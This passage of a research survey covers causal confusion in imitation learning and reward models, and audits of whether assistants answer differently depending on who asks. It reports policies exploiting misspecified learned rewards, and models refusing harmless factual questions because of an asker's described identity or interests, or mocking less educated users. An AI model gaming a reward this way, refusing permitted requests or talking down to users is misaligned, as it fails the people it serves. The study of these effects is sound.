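Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) dispute that the problem is causal. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, they attribute it to covariate shift, a form of distribution shift in which the inputs change but the right response to each input stays the same. The policy's own mistakes produce the shift. If a cloned driver brakes once by mistake, its next input shows that it has just braked, which makes it more likely to brake again. If a policy errs on 1% of the expert's inputs and drives for 100 steps, it would make about one mistake if mistakes did not affect later inputs. When they do, the worst-case number of mistakes grows with the square of the number of steps, which in this example means a mistake at every step.

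Spencer and colleagues also object to the word "confounder", because the supposed confounder in the 2019 experiments is the previous state and action, both of which the learner can see. With unlimited data covering every situation and a network flexible enough to represent the expert, ordinary cloning would find the right policy, so they attribute the failure to limited data or an inadequate model. For cases where the expert visits every state that the learner will reach, they propose running the policy in a simulator to find which states it reaches, then adjusting the training on stored demonstrations to match. They accept that a truly hidden confounder would cause failure even with unlimited data.

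Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, also favor the covariate-shift explanation, but they study a case where the expert has information the learner lacks. An expert repeatedly pulls one of five levers and knows which is correct. The learner doesn't know, but after each pull it gets a signal of right or wrong, which is sometimes false. In principle, it can work out the correct lever by trying them.

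Say that the expert pulls the correct lever 90% of the time and the signal is false 30% of the time. The learner pulls lever 1 at random, and the signal is "wrong". The probability that lever 1 is nevertheless correct should now be 0.3 / (0.3 + 4 × 0.7), or about 10%. But a cloned policy has only ever seen histories in which the expert did the pulling, and an expert who pulls lever 1 is probably right. It multiplies in the expert's probability of that pull, 0.9 if lever 1 is correct and 0.025 if another lever is:

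(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.025 × 0.7) ≈ 79%

The policy therefore pulls lever 1 again, and each further pull multiplies the odds by 36 again. In the experiments, policies that got stuck this way kept repeating their first choice and did no better than chance after 2,000 steps. Small changes in the two error rates determined whether this happened. In this example, the policy can escape only if the signal is false less than about 3% of the time, but the limit is about 20% if the expert errs half the time. Methods that let the learner act during training did well wherever the signal carried any information, because they don't treat the learner's own pulls as evidence about the correct lever.

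Both sides agree that the policy relies on its previous action. Changing that action in a single recorded frame would confirm the reliance without explaining it. Adding demonstrations in which the previous action was a mistake and the expert corrects it would be more informative. The reliance should then disappear if the learner can see everything that guides the expert, but some of it should remain if a hidden factor is involved. The 2019 results don't settle which explanation is right. Some policies did catch up when trained on many more demonstrations, as Spencer and colleagues would expect, but a good driver's recordings contain few mistakes, so adding more of them barely improves coverage.

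Interaction doesn't solve every hidden-factor problem either. According to *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021), imitation can't identify the right policy if the true reward depends on a hidden factor whose distribution differs between the demonstrations and use. A learner that also receives the reward can still identify it. The medical assistant's problem is harder when its mix of doctors and laypeople changes, because nobody can supply the true reward.

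### Preference pairs in place of demonstrations

A reward model doesn't take its own past scores as inputs, so it has no direct counterpart to the braking loop. It still has to score unfamiliar situations, because the policy is trained to find whatever earns a high score. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) measured the consequences in three tasks: moving a robot arm's tip to a target (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm.

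The researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward and replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones, which gave them 324 recordings ranging from skilled to useless. They paired every recording with every other and used the true reward to decide which of the two was preferred, producing 52,326 preferences. A small neural network learned to predict these preferences through the Bradley-Terry formula. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

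| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Poor optimization can't explain these failures. In the feeding task, the learned reward gave the policy trained on it 277 points and the much better policy 124, so training did find behavior that the reward model scored highly.

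In the feeding task, let d be the spoon's position relative to the mouth along one axis, negative in front of the face and positive behind it. The true reward penalises distance, so it contains the term −|d|. In nearly all the recordings the spoon approaches from the front, where d is negative and −|d| equals d. A reward model that has learned "higher d is better" therefore ranks almost every recorded pair correctly. But the true reward peaks at the mouth, while the learned reward keeps rising beyond it, so the policy moves the spoon past the mouth and behind the head. Test pairs don't reveal the error because they come from the same kind of recordings.

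In the Reacher recordings, reward correlated slightly with joint speed. The reward model therefore gave speed a small positive weight, which hardly mattered at ordinary speeds. The policy then folded the arm and spun it much faster than in any recording, so the speed term outweighed the term for distance to the target.

More preference data helped some tasks much more than others. As the dataset grew from 780 pairs to 7,140 and then 52,326, the success rate at feeding rose from 6% to 44% and then 60%, but at scratching it rose only from 0% to 1.3%. Half-Cheetah, whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, was an exception to the general pattern. With the two larger datasets, its reward model no longer scored the poor policy clearly above the good one, and the remaining failure came mostly from the policy's training.

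These networks started from random weights, so their errors can't come from earlier training. The researchers measured how the score changes with each input and found that the errors also had a consistent direction.

### Distractors, noisy labels and hidden causes

Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions one at a time. Removing inputs that play no part in the true reward, such as joint angles and speeds, greatly improved performance on Reacher, and performance fell almost linearly as they put the inputs back. Removing such inputs didn't help with feeding, where the misleading input is the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which can't be removed because it is a real cause of the preferences.

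In one version, simulated raters chose between recordings at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities instead of always picking the better one. The policies became far worse, even though this mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs in the runs where the researchers counted, and accuracy on new pairs was at least as high as before. To see why, the researchers measured the distance between the learned reward and the true one, where zero means equivalent. In the feeding task, the reward model trained on noisy labels was closer to the truth than the one trained on clean labels when measured on recordings like those used for training (0.136 against 0.165), but further away in the situations that policies reached (0.164 against 0.130).

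The hidden-cause experiment most closely resembles a dataset that leaves out who the rater is. When the reward model's inputs included the food's location, the feeding policy succeeded 97.3% of the time. Without that information, success fell to 4.0%, as the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward with the same limited inputs still succeeded 99.0% of the time, so the missing information was needed to learn the reward from preferences, not to feed someone. Without it, the reward model gave extra weight to the spoon's position and to joint movements that had no bearing on the true reward. The theory of missing causes predicts this kind of shift.

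Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built spurious correlations into six small grid worlds. "Offline" means that the reward model learns from a fixed set of recordings. In three of the worlds, an agent walks to a goal while carrying a glass of water that ripples as it moves. The agent usually stops only at the goal, so still water coincides with success, although the water would settle wherever the agent stopped. In the other three, the cue comes from the surroundings. For example, the goal is in its usual place 90% of the time during training but can be elsewhere in the test.

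Their method selects the comparisons that should most reduce the reward model's uncertainty. It also keeps the recordings in a single ranking, so placing a new one shows how it compares with every other. With the same number of comparisons, the method raised the average return in a world with lava from 8.7 to 17.7. Under standard training, some of the five runs in that world learned the right goal and others the spurious one, so an auditor who tested a single run could have missed the problem. The evidence for the method is modest, and every method did poorly in the task of walking to a particular door.

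### Showing the learner what matters

Recent work collects more from people than their actions or choices. For *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded where people looked during 1,160 minutes of Atari play and 71 minutes of simulated driving. During training, they penalised the policy's image network when its activity was concentrated away from where the player was looking. The policy doesn't need gaze data after training.

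The researchers repeated the 2019 test with the previous action printed on the screen. Across 15 games, the gaze penalty raised scores by an average of 27% over ordinary cloning, compared with 13% in the unmodified games. The larger gain with the printed number suggests that gaze helps against the planted cue, but it doesn't remove the cue's effect. In DemonAttack, printing the number lowered ordinary cloning's score from 734 to 263, and the gaze penalty brought it back to 437. In the driving simulator, the gain was about 8%. The method assumes that the player's gaze doesn't respond to misleading cues, and the researchers acknowledge that even experts get distracted. It also isn't designed for cues spread over time, so a policy that infers the last action from successive frames can still copy it.

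In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), the teacher points out the relevant objects directly. Suppose a cup always stands next to a bowl while a person shows a robot how to make coffee. The robot could learn to reach for the cup or for the place beside the bowl. The teacher therefore puts a physical marker on the cup and says "pick up the cup". The system blacks out everything in the images except the marked or named objects and trains a policy on what is left. It then trains another network to extract the same features from the full images, so the robot can later work without markers or instructions.

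In one simulated test, the robot learned to lift a block from the left and right of a table and then had to lift it from the middle. It did much better than robots trained with five other methods, including some that used pretrained vision and language models. In a study with human teachers, robots trained this way also performed better for the same amount of teaching time. But the teacher has to know what matters and be able to point to it. Unlike a cup, the medical training that makes a doctor prefer a technical answer can't be identified with a marker. For reasons like this, researchers have turned to written explanations.

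Policies have changed since 2019, and many robots now run vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) review reports that such policies can base their actions on the camera's viewpoint, which is a contextual cue, and ignore the instruction. They write that each known case of causal confusion "has so far needed its own fix", apart from the general but demanding remedy of asking an expert during use. None of the case-specific fixes has been shown to work on another case. They therefore consider the problem a continuing hazard, whether it is called causal confusion or covariate shift.

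Guo and colleagues describe a small network that learns to correct a large, fixed policy from moments when a human operator takes over. The network's target is the operator's action minus the fixed policy's action. If the network also receives the fixed policy's action as an input, it can produce the second part of the target by negating that input. Guo and colleagues prove that the task is then equivalent to learning the operator's whole action from scratch. That might be harmless with a large network and unlimited corrections, but a small network can't learn the whole action from a few takeovers. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad, the fixed policy succeeded 57.5% of the time on its own, 95.0% with a correcting network that didn't receive its action, and 40.0% with one that did. They could fix the problem by withholding the input only because they already knew which input caused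 it.

### What simulated labels leave out

In the experiments by Tien and colleagues, a preference depends only on the two recordings and a formula. There is no asker whose background could influence both the question and the choice. The cues are mostly features of the behaviour, such as joint speed, so they are more like answer length than who is asking. The usual goal position in the grid worlds is closer to a contextual cue, but the researchers chose how often it was misleading, so the results can't show how often people's choices contain such a correlation.

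The simulated mistakes are also simpler than human ones. Tien and colleagues tried random choices, flipped labels, raters who gave less weight to the early part of a recording, and raters who skipped pairs in which both recordings were bad. None of these simulates a rater who mistakes a cue for quality. A person might assume that a smooth arm movement is more careful, or that a confident answer is better informed, and make the same error in thousands of comparisons. More labels from the same people would only reinforce that error in the reward model.

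With human preferences, there is also no true reward to check the learned one against. The feeding simulator scores comfort by a fixed formula that includes factors such as spilled food and the force on the person. But two patients might disagree about how fast the spoon should come, and the same patient might want something different when tired. With real raters, a gap between the learned reward and a researcher's formula could mean that the model picked up a spurious cue or that the formula left out something the patients cared about.

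## Audits of reward models and preference datasets

Researchers can audit what a reward model has learned even when no true reward exists to compare it with. They test which features predict the model's scores or the choices in its training dataset, and ideally compare the two sets of results. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a set of surface features correlated at +0.36 with the preferences of trained reward models and at −0.12 with those of people, so the models rewarded features that people, if anything, slightly disliked.

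Contextual cues are harder to audit than those features of the answers, because both answers in a pair have the same asker and few datasets record much about the asker.

### Which choices a reward model memorizes

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) used two datasets that record a lot about their users. PRISM contains ratings from 1,396 people in 38 countries. Each person wrote prompts, received up to four answers from a pool of 21 language models, and scored every answer from 1 to 100. The model with the highest score then supplied the answers for the rest of the conversation. In the other dataset, Community, from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a single model wrote four answers to each prompt and the user picked the best. Verhoeven and colleagues used a balanced English-language part of it, with about 770 users in India and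 the United States. In both datasets, the person who asks also judges the answers, which makes confounding likely.

A reward model can predict a choice because it has learned a general rule or because it has stored that particular choice. Counterfactual memorization measures the difference. For each preference pair it is

(average probability of the user's choice, from models trained on the pair) − (average probability of the user's choice, from models not trained on it)

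If models trained on a pair give the user's choice an average probability of 0.90 and models trained without it give 0.40, the memorization score is 0.50. If the two averages are 0.95 and 0.93, the score is only 0.02, because other people's choices were enough to predict this one. A pair that every model gets wrong scores near zero too, so the researchers also analysed the two averages separately.

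Estimating these averages takes many models, so Verhoeven and colleagues drew 25 training subsets from each dataset. Each pair appeared in 20 subsets and was absent from the other five. All of a user's pairs were left out together, so that a model couldn't learn someone's taste from their other choices. The researchers trained each reward model from a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, making three passes over the preference pairs. Accuracy on new pairs peaked after one pass, at 65% for PRISM and 72% for Community, and fell to 63% and 69% after three. They deliberately trained past the peak to study memorization, so a developer who stops earlier should see less of it.

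To find out what predicts the memorization scores, they then described each answer with 84 features, such as its length, its politeness and whether it refuses the request, and added what the datasets record about users and ratings. A small neural network predicted each pair's score from these features, and a standard attribution method (SHAP) estimated how much each feature contributed to each prediction. The features explained 39% of the variation in scores in PRISM and about a third in Community.

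| Group of features | Average contribution, PRISM | Average contribution, Community |
|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote the answer | 0.45 | same model throughout |
| Gap between users' ratings of the two answers | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Length and complexity | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Compliance, refusal and similar behaviours | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Facts about the user | 0.06 | 0.19 |

In both datasets, the models fitted most closely the pairs with a large rating gap, where users had a clear favourite. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a waste, since close calls are the ones that general rules don't settle. In PRISM, the pattern arises partly because the training objective included the rating gap.

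With length, by contrast, the models tended to favour the longer answer in unseen pairs and had to memorize the cases where a shorter one won. This tendency isn't entirely the models' error. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) audited the PRISM ratings and found that they were associated with length, formatting and refusal language at least as strongly as with text measures of the qualities the raters had said they cared about.

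### Who wrote the answer, and who joined late

In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorization was which of the 21 language models had written the answers. The reward models never received the language models' names, but each language model has a recognisable style. The reward models' average scores ranked the language models much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.85. When people preferred an answer from a usually weaker language model, the reward models did much worse on that pair unless they had trained on it.

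People may have good reasons to prefer one writer's answers to another's. If so, the writer's style, which is a cue in the answer, predicts quality that the reward model can't measure directly, and the reward model gives weight to style because it correlates with that quality. Relying on style helps while the same 21 models write the answers, but it could mislead the reward model when a new model writes them.

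In Community, facts about the user had the second-largest effect, after the rating gap. Most of that effect came from users with at most a secondary education. Reward models that had not trained on these users' choices predicted them much less well. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between this group and other users in their English or topics of conversation. The biggest difference was in recruitment. Nearly everyone in the group joined through a second wave, which Community's creators had run to reach people with less education.

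A recruitment wave is a clear case of a cue about who is asking, since it describes the person and not any of the four answers. Education could give someone a reason to want a simpler explanation, but nobody prefers an answer because of the wave they joined in. The reward model doesn't receive this information as an input, so it would have to infer the wave from how these users write, as the medical assistant infers a profession from clinical wording.

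Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models memorize this trait through the users' prompts and preferences, but their design supports a weaker claim. A training subset that left out one second-wave user still contained most of the others, so a model that had learned a rule for the whole wave could have predicted the missing user's choices well. The models predicted them poorly, which suggests that they stored these users' choices one by one. The wave had only about 100 members, so there may also have been too few examples for the models to learn a shared rule.

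Carelessness would produce the same result, because careless choices are hard to predict until a model has memorised them. *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024), a study of people labelling paraphrases, found that those who joined later passed fewer quality checks and took longer, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. Nobody has checked whether this happened in Community. Education could also explain the result, since it overlaps almost completely with the wave. A more direct test would score the same two answers under prompts from each wave and check whether the gap between their scores shifts in a consistent direction.

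Verhoeven and colleagues describe their results as associations and note that five held-out runs per pair give noisy estimates. They repeated the analysis with a 3-billion-parameter model and fewer subsets. The memorization scores correlated strongly across the two sizes, and the larger model memorized slightly more. They plot this comparison for PRISM, so it supports the finding about writers more than the one about the recruitment wave. Both models are far smaller than those that leading developers use.

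### "I am a woman" inside the answer

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, put a short statement such as "I am a woman" or "I am a man" in front of an answer and recorded which version the reward model favoured.

Their main data came from Stanford Human Preferences, which collects posts and comments from Reddit and treats the comment with more upvotes as the preferred one. They used four forums, on legal advice, simple explanations, human resources and academia, and also tested Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. They trained reward models from seven language models with 350 million to 13 billion parameters.

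With Llama 2 7B and the legal-advice data, the reward model favoured "I am a woman" over no statement in 98.8% of cases. That figure overstates the effect of gender, because "I am a man" also beat no statement in 93.0% of cases. Most of the preference could come from adding any personal statement. Comparing the two statements directly is more informative because they differ by only one word, and "I am a woman" won 90.5% of those comparisons. Kumar and colleagues didn't test a neutral sentence or a reworded version of each statement, so the reward model's general sensitivity to added or reworded text is unknown.

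A win rate also doesn't measure the size of an effect, since a tiny but consistent bonus would produce a win every time. Kumar and colleagues therefore added the statements to pairs of different answers and measured how often the model still ranked the better one first. Without the statements, the model ranked the better answer first 79% of the time.

| Before the better answer | Before the worse answer | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
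|---|---|---|
| "I am a woman" | nothing | +9.0 |
| nothing | "I am a woman" | −18.0 |
| "I am a man" | nothing | +1.6 |
| nothing | "I am a man" | −3.7 |
| "I am a woman" | "I am a man" | +5.8 |
| "I am a man" | "I am a woman" | −9.2 |
| "I am a woman" | "I am a woman" | −0.1 |

Swapping the two gender statements between the answers changed accuracy by 15 points, while giving both answers the same statement hardly changed it. On the human-resources forum, putting "I am a man" before the better answer and "I am a woman" before the worse one lowered the same model's accuracy to 47%, worse than guessing. Statements about race had similar effects with the legal-advice data, where "I am black" beat "I am white" in 79% of cases.

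The reward models' preferences depended on the dataset. Across the Reddit forums, they favoured answers with "I am a woman" over answers with "I am a man" or no statement of gender. With HH-RLHF, whose answers come from a language model, they favoured answers with no such statement. Kumar and colleagues suggest this is because a claim to be human looks out of place in a machine's answer.

This reversal is evidence that the preferences come from the data. The researchers also prompted each language model, before any preference training, to choose the better of two answers. The models' preferences differed. For example, Flan-T5-Large strongly favoured "white" over "hispanic", and Falcon-7B did the opposite. After training on the Reddit data, their preferences became similar, but they should have remained different if the effect came only from the starting models. The before-and-after comparison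 is imperfect because the first measurement uses the probability of the word "1" or "2" and the second uses a trained score. The study doesn't identify which property of the Reddit comments produced the similar preferences.

These results concern the identity of the person answering. On Reddit, the asker writes the post and someone else comments, so "I am a woman" in a comment describes the adviser. Because the statement appears in only one of the answers, its effect doesn't cancel in the Bradley-Terry formula. A policy trained on such scores would get more reward by claiming to be a woman, which is different from answering women differently. To test the effect of the asker's identity, researchers would have to put the statement in the post and measure how it changes the score gap between two different answers, since the gap between identical answers is always zero.

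Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, gave reward models paired texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. On average, the models matched human preferences 4% less often for the African American Language texts. A reward term that depends only on the prompt would cancel when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so it can't cause this drop.

Average scores are less reliable for comparing groups. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) reports statistically significant differences in average reward between groups for all eight reward models tested, but where the groups' prompts differ, these averages include a prompt-dependent part of the score that training does not determine.

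### Do different raters prefer different answers?

A rater's group can become a contextual cue only if the groups prefer different answers and their prompts reveal which group they belong to. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested for differences between groups by asking 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. Each person rated five prompt-answer pairs from a shared pool of 1,761 for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities.

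Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. The raters hadn't written the prompts, so these differences can't come from groups asking about different things, and the prompts don't reveal who the rater is. Individuals also varied a great deal within each group. Agreement about toxicity within the groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, so someone's group wouldn't predict their rating very well.

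Demographic groups don't always differ in their judgments. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) had 550 raters judge which of two actions was preferable in everyday scenarios, with ten raters per scenario. Raters in all the recorded demographic groups were similarly likely to choose the action that expressed a given trait, although an overall tendency can hide opposite differences in particular scenarios.

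Reward models match some groups' opinions better than others. According to *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), the amount of agreement varies by model, but the groups rank consistently across models. This alone doesn't show that the raters' identities caused the pattern, because the models may all have learned it earlier, from training on web text.

### The order of the answers

The order in which a rater sees two answers does not make either one better. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found that annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Raters may favour what they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second answers. Separate helpfulness ratings of each answer favoured the second by a similar margin, as would be expected if the second answers were better, but order could have affected those ratings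 too.

Randomizing the order of the answers separates the two explanations. In the data behind *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), where the order was random, people chose the second answer almost exactly half the time. All three language models that judged the same answers favoured the second, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. Developers who replace human raters with language models may therefore introduce an order effect that the human choices didn't have.

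Most reward models score each answer separately, so the order of the two answers is not part of their input. If the order is random, a rater's habit of choosing the second answer only makes the labels noisier. Reward models that take both answers as input together can be affected by their order. One such model, RRM-7B, scored 75.8% on an instruction-following test with the answers in one order and 29.6% in another, according to *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026).

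A trained model can develop an order effect that doesn't come from the raters. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes an evaluator trained on HH-RLHF pairs in random order, so the order held no information about people's choices. In 75.8% of test pairs, the evaluator favoured whichever reply came first, both before and after the replies were swapped. The study's first version always put the preferred reply first in testing and reported 94.9% accuracy, which mostly reflected the order.

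### The time of rating

The best evidence on the effect of time comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one, a tie or "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million of these votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on models with fixed versions.

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the period. The rise persisted when the researchers controlled for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts. They also tracked individual voters by a code derived from the network address, and found that the share among the same voter's votes rose by 1.90 points a month. People who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote.

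The choice between the two answers was much steadier. In 2024, the year with most of the votes, the stronger model's share of decisive votes changed by an estimated 0.00 points a month (standard error 0.13). The researchers' explanation is that people compare each answer with a standard that rises as AI improves. A higher standard makes both answers less acceptable but needn't change which one is better.

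In preference training, such a rise acts like a term that depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. It doesn't cancel in labels that mark a single answer as acceptable or unacceptable, so combining those labels from different years mixes different standards. The share of wins stayed steady, but tastes may still have changed in ways that offset each other, such as a growing dislike of long answers in one field and a growing liking for them in another. The researchers couldn't check this because the voting log contains no answer texts. They also didn't test whether a reward model learns any of this drift.

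In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average length of a run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, and agreement fell most steeply in the batches where long runs became more common. This pattern suggests fatigue. The way an answer arrives can also affect votes. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) reports that answers replayed from storage lost blind votes to newly generated answers to the same prompts, in a sample of 1,005 decisive votes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a framework for auditing effects of the rater's state during labelling. It describes these effects as plausible and testable but doesn't claim to have found them in any deployed model.

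Little research has examined whether reward models learn from the time of rating. Even *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024), which proposes a version of DPO for preferences that change over time, had to create the change artificially. One of its datasets starts with one country's opinions and blends in another's over 100 time steps.

### From scores to answers

A shift in a reward model's scores doesn't necessarily change the assistant's behaviour. In RLHF, the policy earns rewards only for answers it writes, and a penalty for moving away from its starting point limits how far those rewards can change it. An assistant that never opens an answer with "I am a woman" would gain nothing from the preference that Kumar and colleagues found. But a small bias can grow, as the slight weight on joint speed did in the Reacher simulation.

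Ali and colleagues used DPO to train seven language models on the ratings of different groups, with equal numbers of ratings from each. Models trained on women's ratings produced answers with toxicity scores 3.5 percentage points lower than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White raters' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than those trained on Black raters'. In all three comparisons, the better score came from training on the group that had judged the original answers more strictly. By comparison, training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 24 points relative to no training.

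Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, did the scoring and agreed with human experts 85% of the time. The experiment shows that the choice of raters can change a finished model's answers. But it compared models trained on different people's ratings and didn't vary who was asking, so it doesn't show whether any of the models would answer a woman differently from a man.

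## Experiments that change only who is asking or how they write

Researchers test whether an assistant answers, say, a woman differently from a man by giving it counterfactual pairs, which are prompts that differ only in what they reveal about the asker. The cue can be a name, a short biography, a dialect or a whole earlier conversation. For example, a question about unexplained weight loss might follow the note "User name is Tyrone" in one prompt and a different name in the other. One changed answer could be chance, so researchers repeat the test with hundreds or thousands of questions. They draw several answers to each prompt or record the probability that the model gives to "yes" and "no", then compare how often each kind of asker gets a correct answer, a refusal or a certain recommendation.

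### Which answers should stay the same

A doctor and a layperson may reasonably get different explanations of the same lab result. Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, accept that phrasing and complexity can vary with the asker, but hold that the facts should not. They therefore took questions from five datasets with short, checkable answers and kept a question only if both a classifier trained on human judgements of subjectivity and a prompted language model rated it objective. This removed about 2% or less of most datasets but 19% of the biomedical research questions, where the right answer can be "maybe".

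Advice can't be checked against a correct answer, so researchers have to argue that the asker's identity is irrelevant. For *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) had a medical doctor confirm that the need to seek care for each symptom in their test did not depend on who had it. Their salary questions state the job, company, location, education and experience, so gender and ethnicity should make no difference. Even so, "What starting salary should I ask for?" can be read as a request for a forecast or for advice. If employers pay women less, a lower figure for a woman could be an accurate forecast but bad advice.

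In most of these experiments, the assistant can answer only with a number, a "yes" or "no", or a choice from a list. This leaves little room for legitimate changes of tone or detail, so a difference between the answers given to different askers is easier to interpret. However, the experiments miss differences in how fully or respectfully an assistant explains itself.

### Self-descriptions and factual questions

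Akpinar and colleagues put a one-line description of the asker before each question. Some descriptions matched the question, such as a chronobiologist in training asking where a pioneer of biological-rhythm research had studied medicine. They drew others, such as an aspiring shipbroker, at random from a public collection. They also tested every model with an instruction to act as an objective question-answering assistant, which made the models steadier. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, random descriptions changed Claude Sonnet 3.5's accuracy by 22% of its original value without this instruction and by 0.3% with it.

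The biomedical questions showed the most consistent effect, even with the instruction in place:

| Model | Accuracy, no description | Matching description | Random description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3 | 40.2% | 47.6% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.0% | 48.2% | 36.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 53.2% | 55.0% | 44.1% |
| Llama 3.2 | 48.0% | 46.3% | 39.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.4% | 50.8% | 45.1% |
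| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.1% | 47.8% | 41.8% |

Random descriptions significantly lowered accuracy in all six models, but made no significant difference to any model on expert-level science questions. Claude Sonnet 3's accuracy on trivia fell from 87.6% to 60.0%, while the newer Sonnet 3.5's fell only from 92.8% to 92.3%.

The researchers labelled 2,000 cases in which adding a random description of the asker had changed whether the answer was correct, to find out why. In 868 of them, the model claimed not to know something it had answered without the description. In 206, it refused because the question seemed irrelevant to the asker. For example, when a professional swimmer from Colombia asked who invented the hovercraft, the model replied only that the question had nothing to do with swimming. In another 65, it refused a harmless question because of what the asker seemed to be. When a "skilled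 safecracker" asked which country's parliament is called the Vouli, the model declined to help with illegal activities. The cases were selected because the answer had changed, so these counts don't show how common such refusals are overall.

The matching descriptions serve as a partial baseline. They also add a line of text about the asker but mostly left accuracy unchanged or raised it, so the extra text alone can't explain the loss. Irrelevance might explain it, because language models are known to lose accuracy when a prompt contains unrelated material. The experiment didn't test prompts with an unrelated sentence about something other than the asker.

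Claude Sonnet 3.5 was less steady when the description concerned the asker's attitude. Its accuracy on SimpleQA dropped from 31.5% to 16.0% for askers described as sceptical and to 14.5% for those described as credulous. Neither description proposes an answer, so the model was not deferring to a claim the user made. The two attitudes are opposites but lowered accuracy by nearly the same amount, so it is hard to say that the model had adapted to either one.

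### Less education and less fluent English

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed short biographies before 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 science exam questions. The paper appeared in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026, but the models (GPT-4, Claude Opus and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3) are several generations old.

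Most of the biographies change several things together. The less educated non-native speaker is Alexei, who writes in broken English about fishing and old cars in his Russian village, while the educated native speaker is a neuroscientist with a Harvard doctorate. The researchers acknowledge that such figures are caricatures and may exaggerate the results. They therefore also wrote pairs of biographies with the same hobbies and very similar language, which differ only in education. The accuracies on the science questions were:

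| Model | No biography | US, high education | US, low education | Iran, high education | Iran, low education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
| Claude Opus | 95.6% | 94.1% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 77.0% | 66.0% |

Claude scored 2.4 points lower for the less educated American than for the highly educated one, and 25.5 points lower for the less educated Iranian than for his highly educated counterpart. GPT-4 showed no significant difference. Llama 3 scored much lower with every biography than with none, and its score dropped more for the highly educated American than for the less educated one. Comparing the less educated American only with the prompt that had no biography would attribute Llama 3's whole drop to education. Comparing the two biographies in each pair shows that Llama 3 scored about 7 points higher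 for the less educated American and 11 points lower for the less educated Iranian.

Refusals account for part of Claude's losses. Across all the experiments, it refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.8% from highly educated foreign users and 3.6% when there was no biography. It declined to tell one less educated foreign user on which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs, saying this wasn't related to fishing, cars or folk music. The researchers annotated responses by hand and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's responses to less educated users and in less than 1% of those to highly educated users. Some responses imitated the user's broken English.

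These effects are large and, for Claude, run in a consistent direction. The experiment did not include paraphrases of each biography, but ordinary sensitivity to wording is unlikely to explain a 25-point gap between two nearly identical texts. It might explain the smaller gaps, such as Claude's 2.4 points for the American pair.

### Earlier conversations as a cue

People seldom give an assistant their biography, but their messages can still hint at who they are. Kearney and colleagues put each of the 8,011 conversations in PRISM before each test question, as if the same person had gone on to ask it. PRISM's participants had reported their age, gender, ethnicity and other details. The study tested Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B on questions about medicine, law, government benefits, salaries and politically charged facts.

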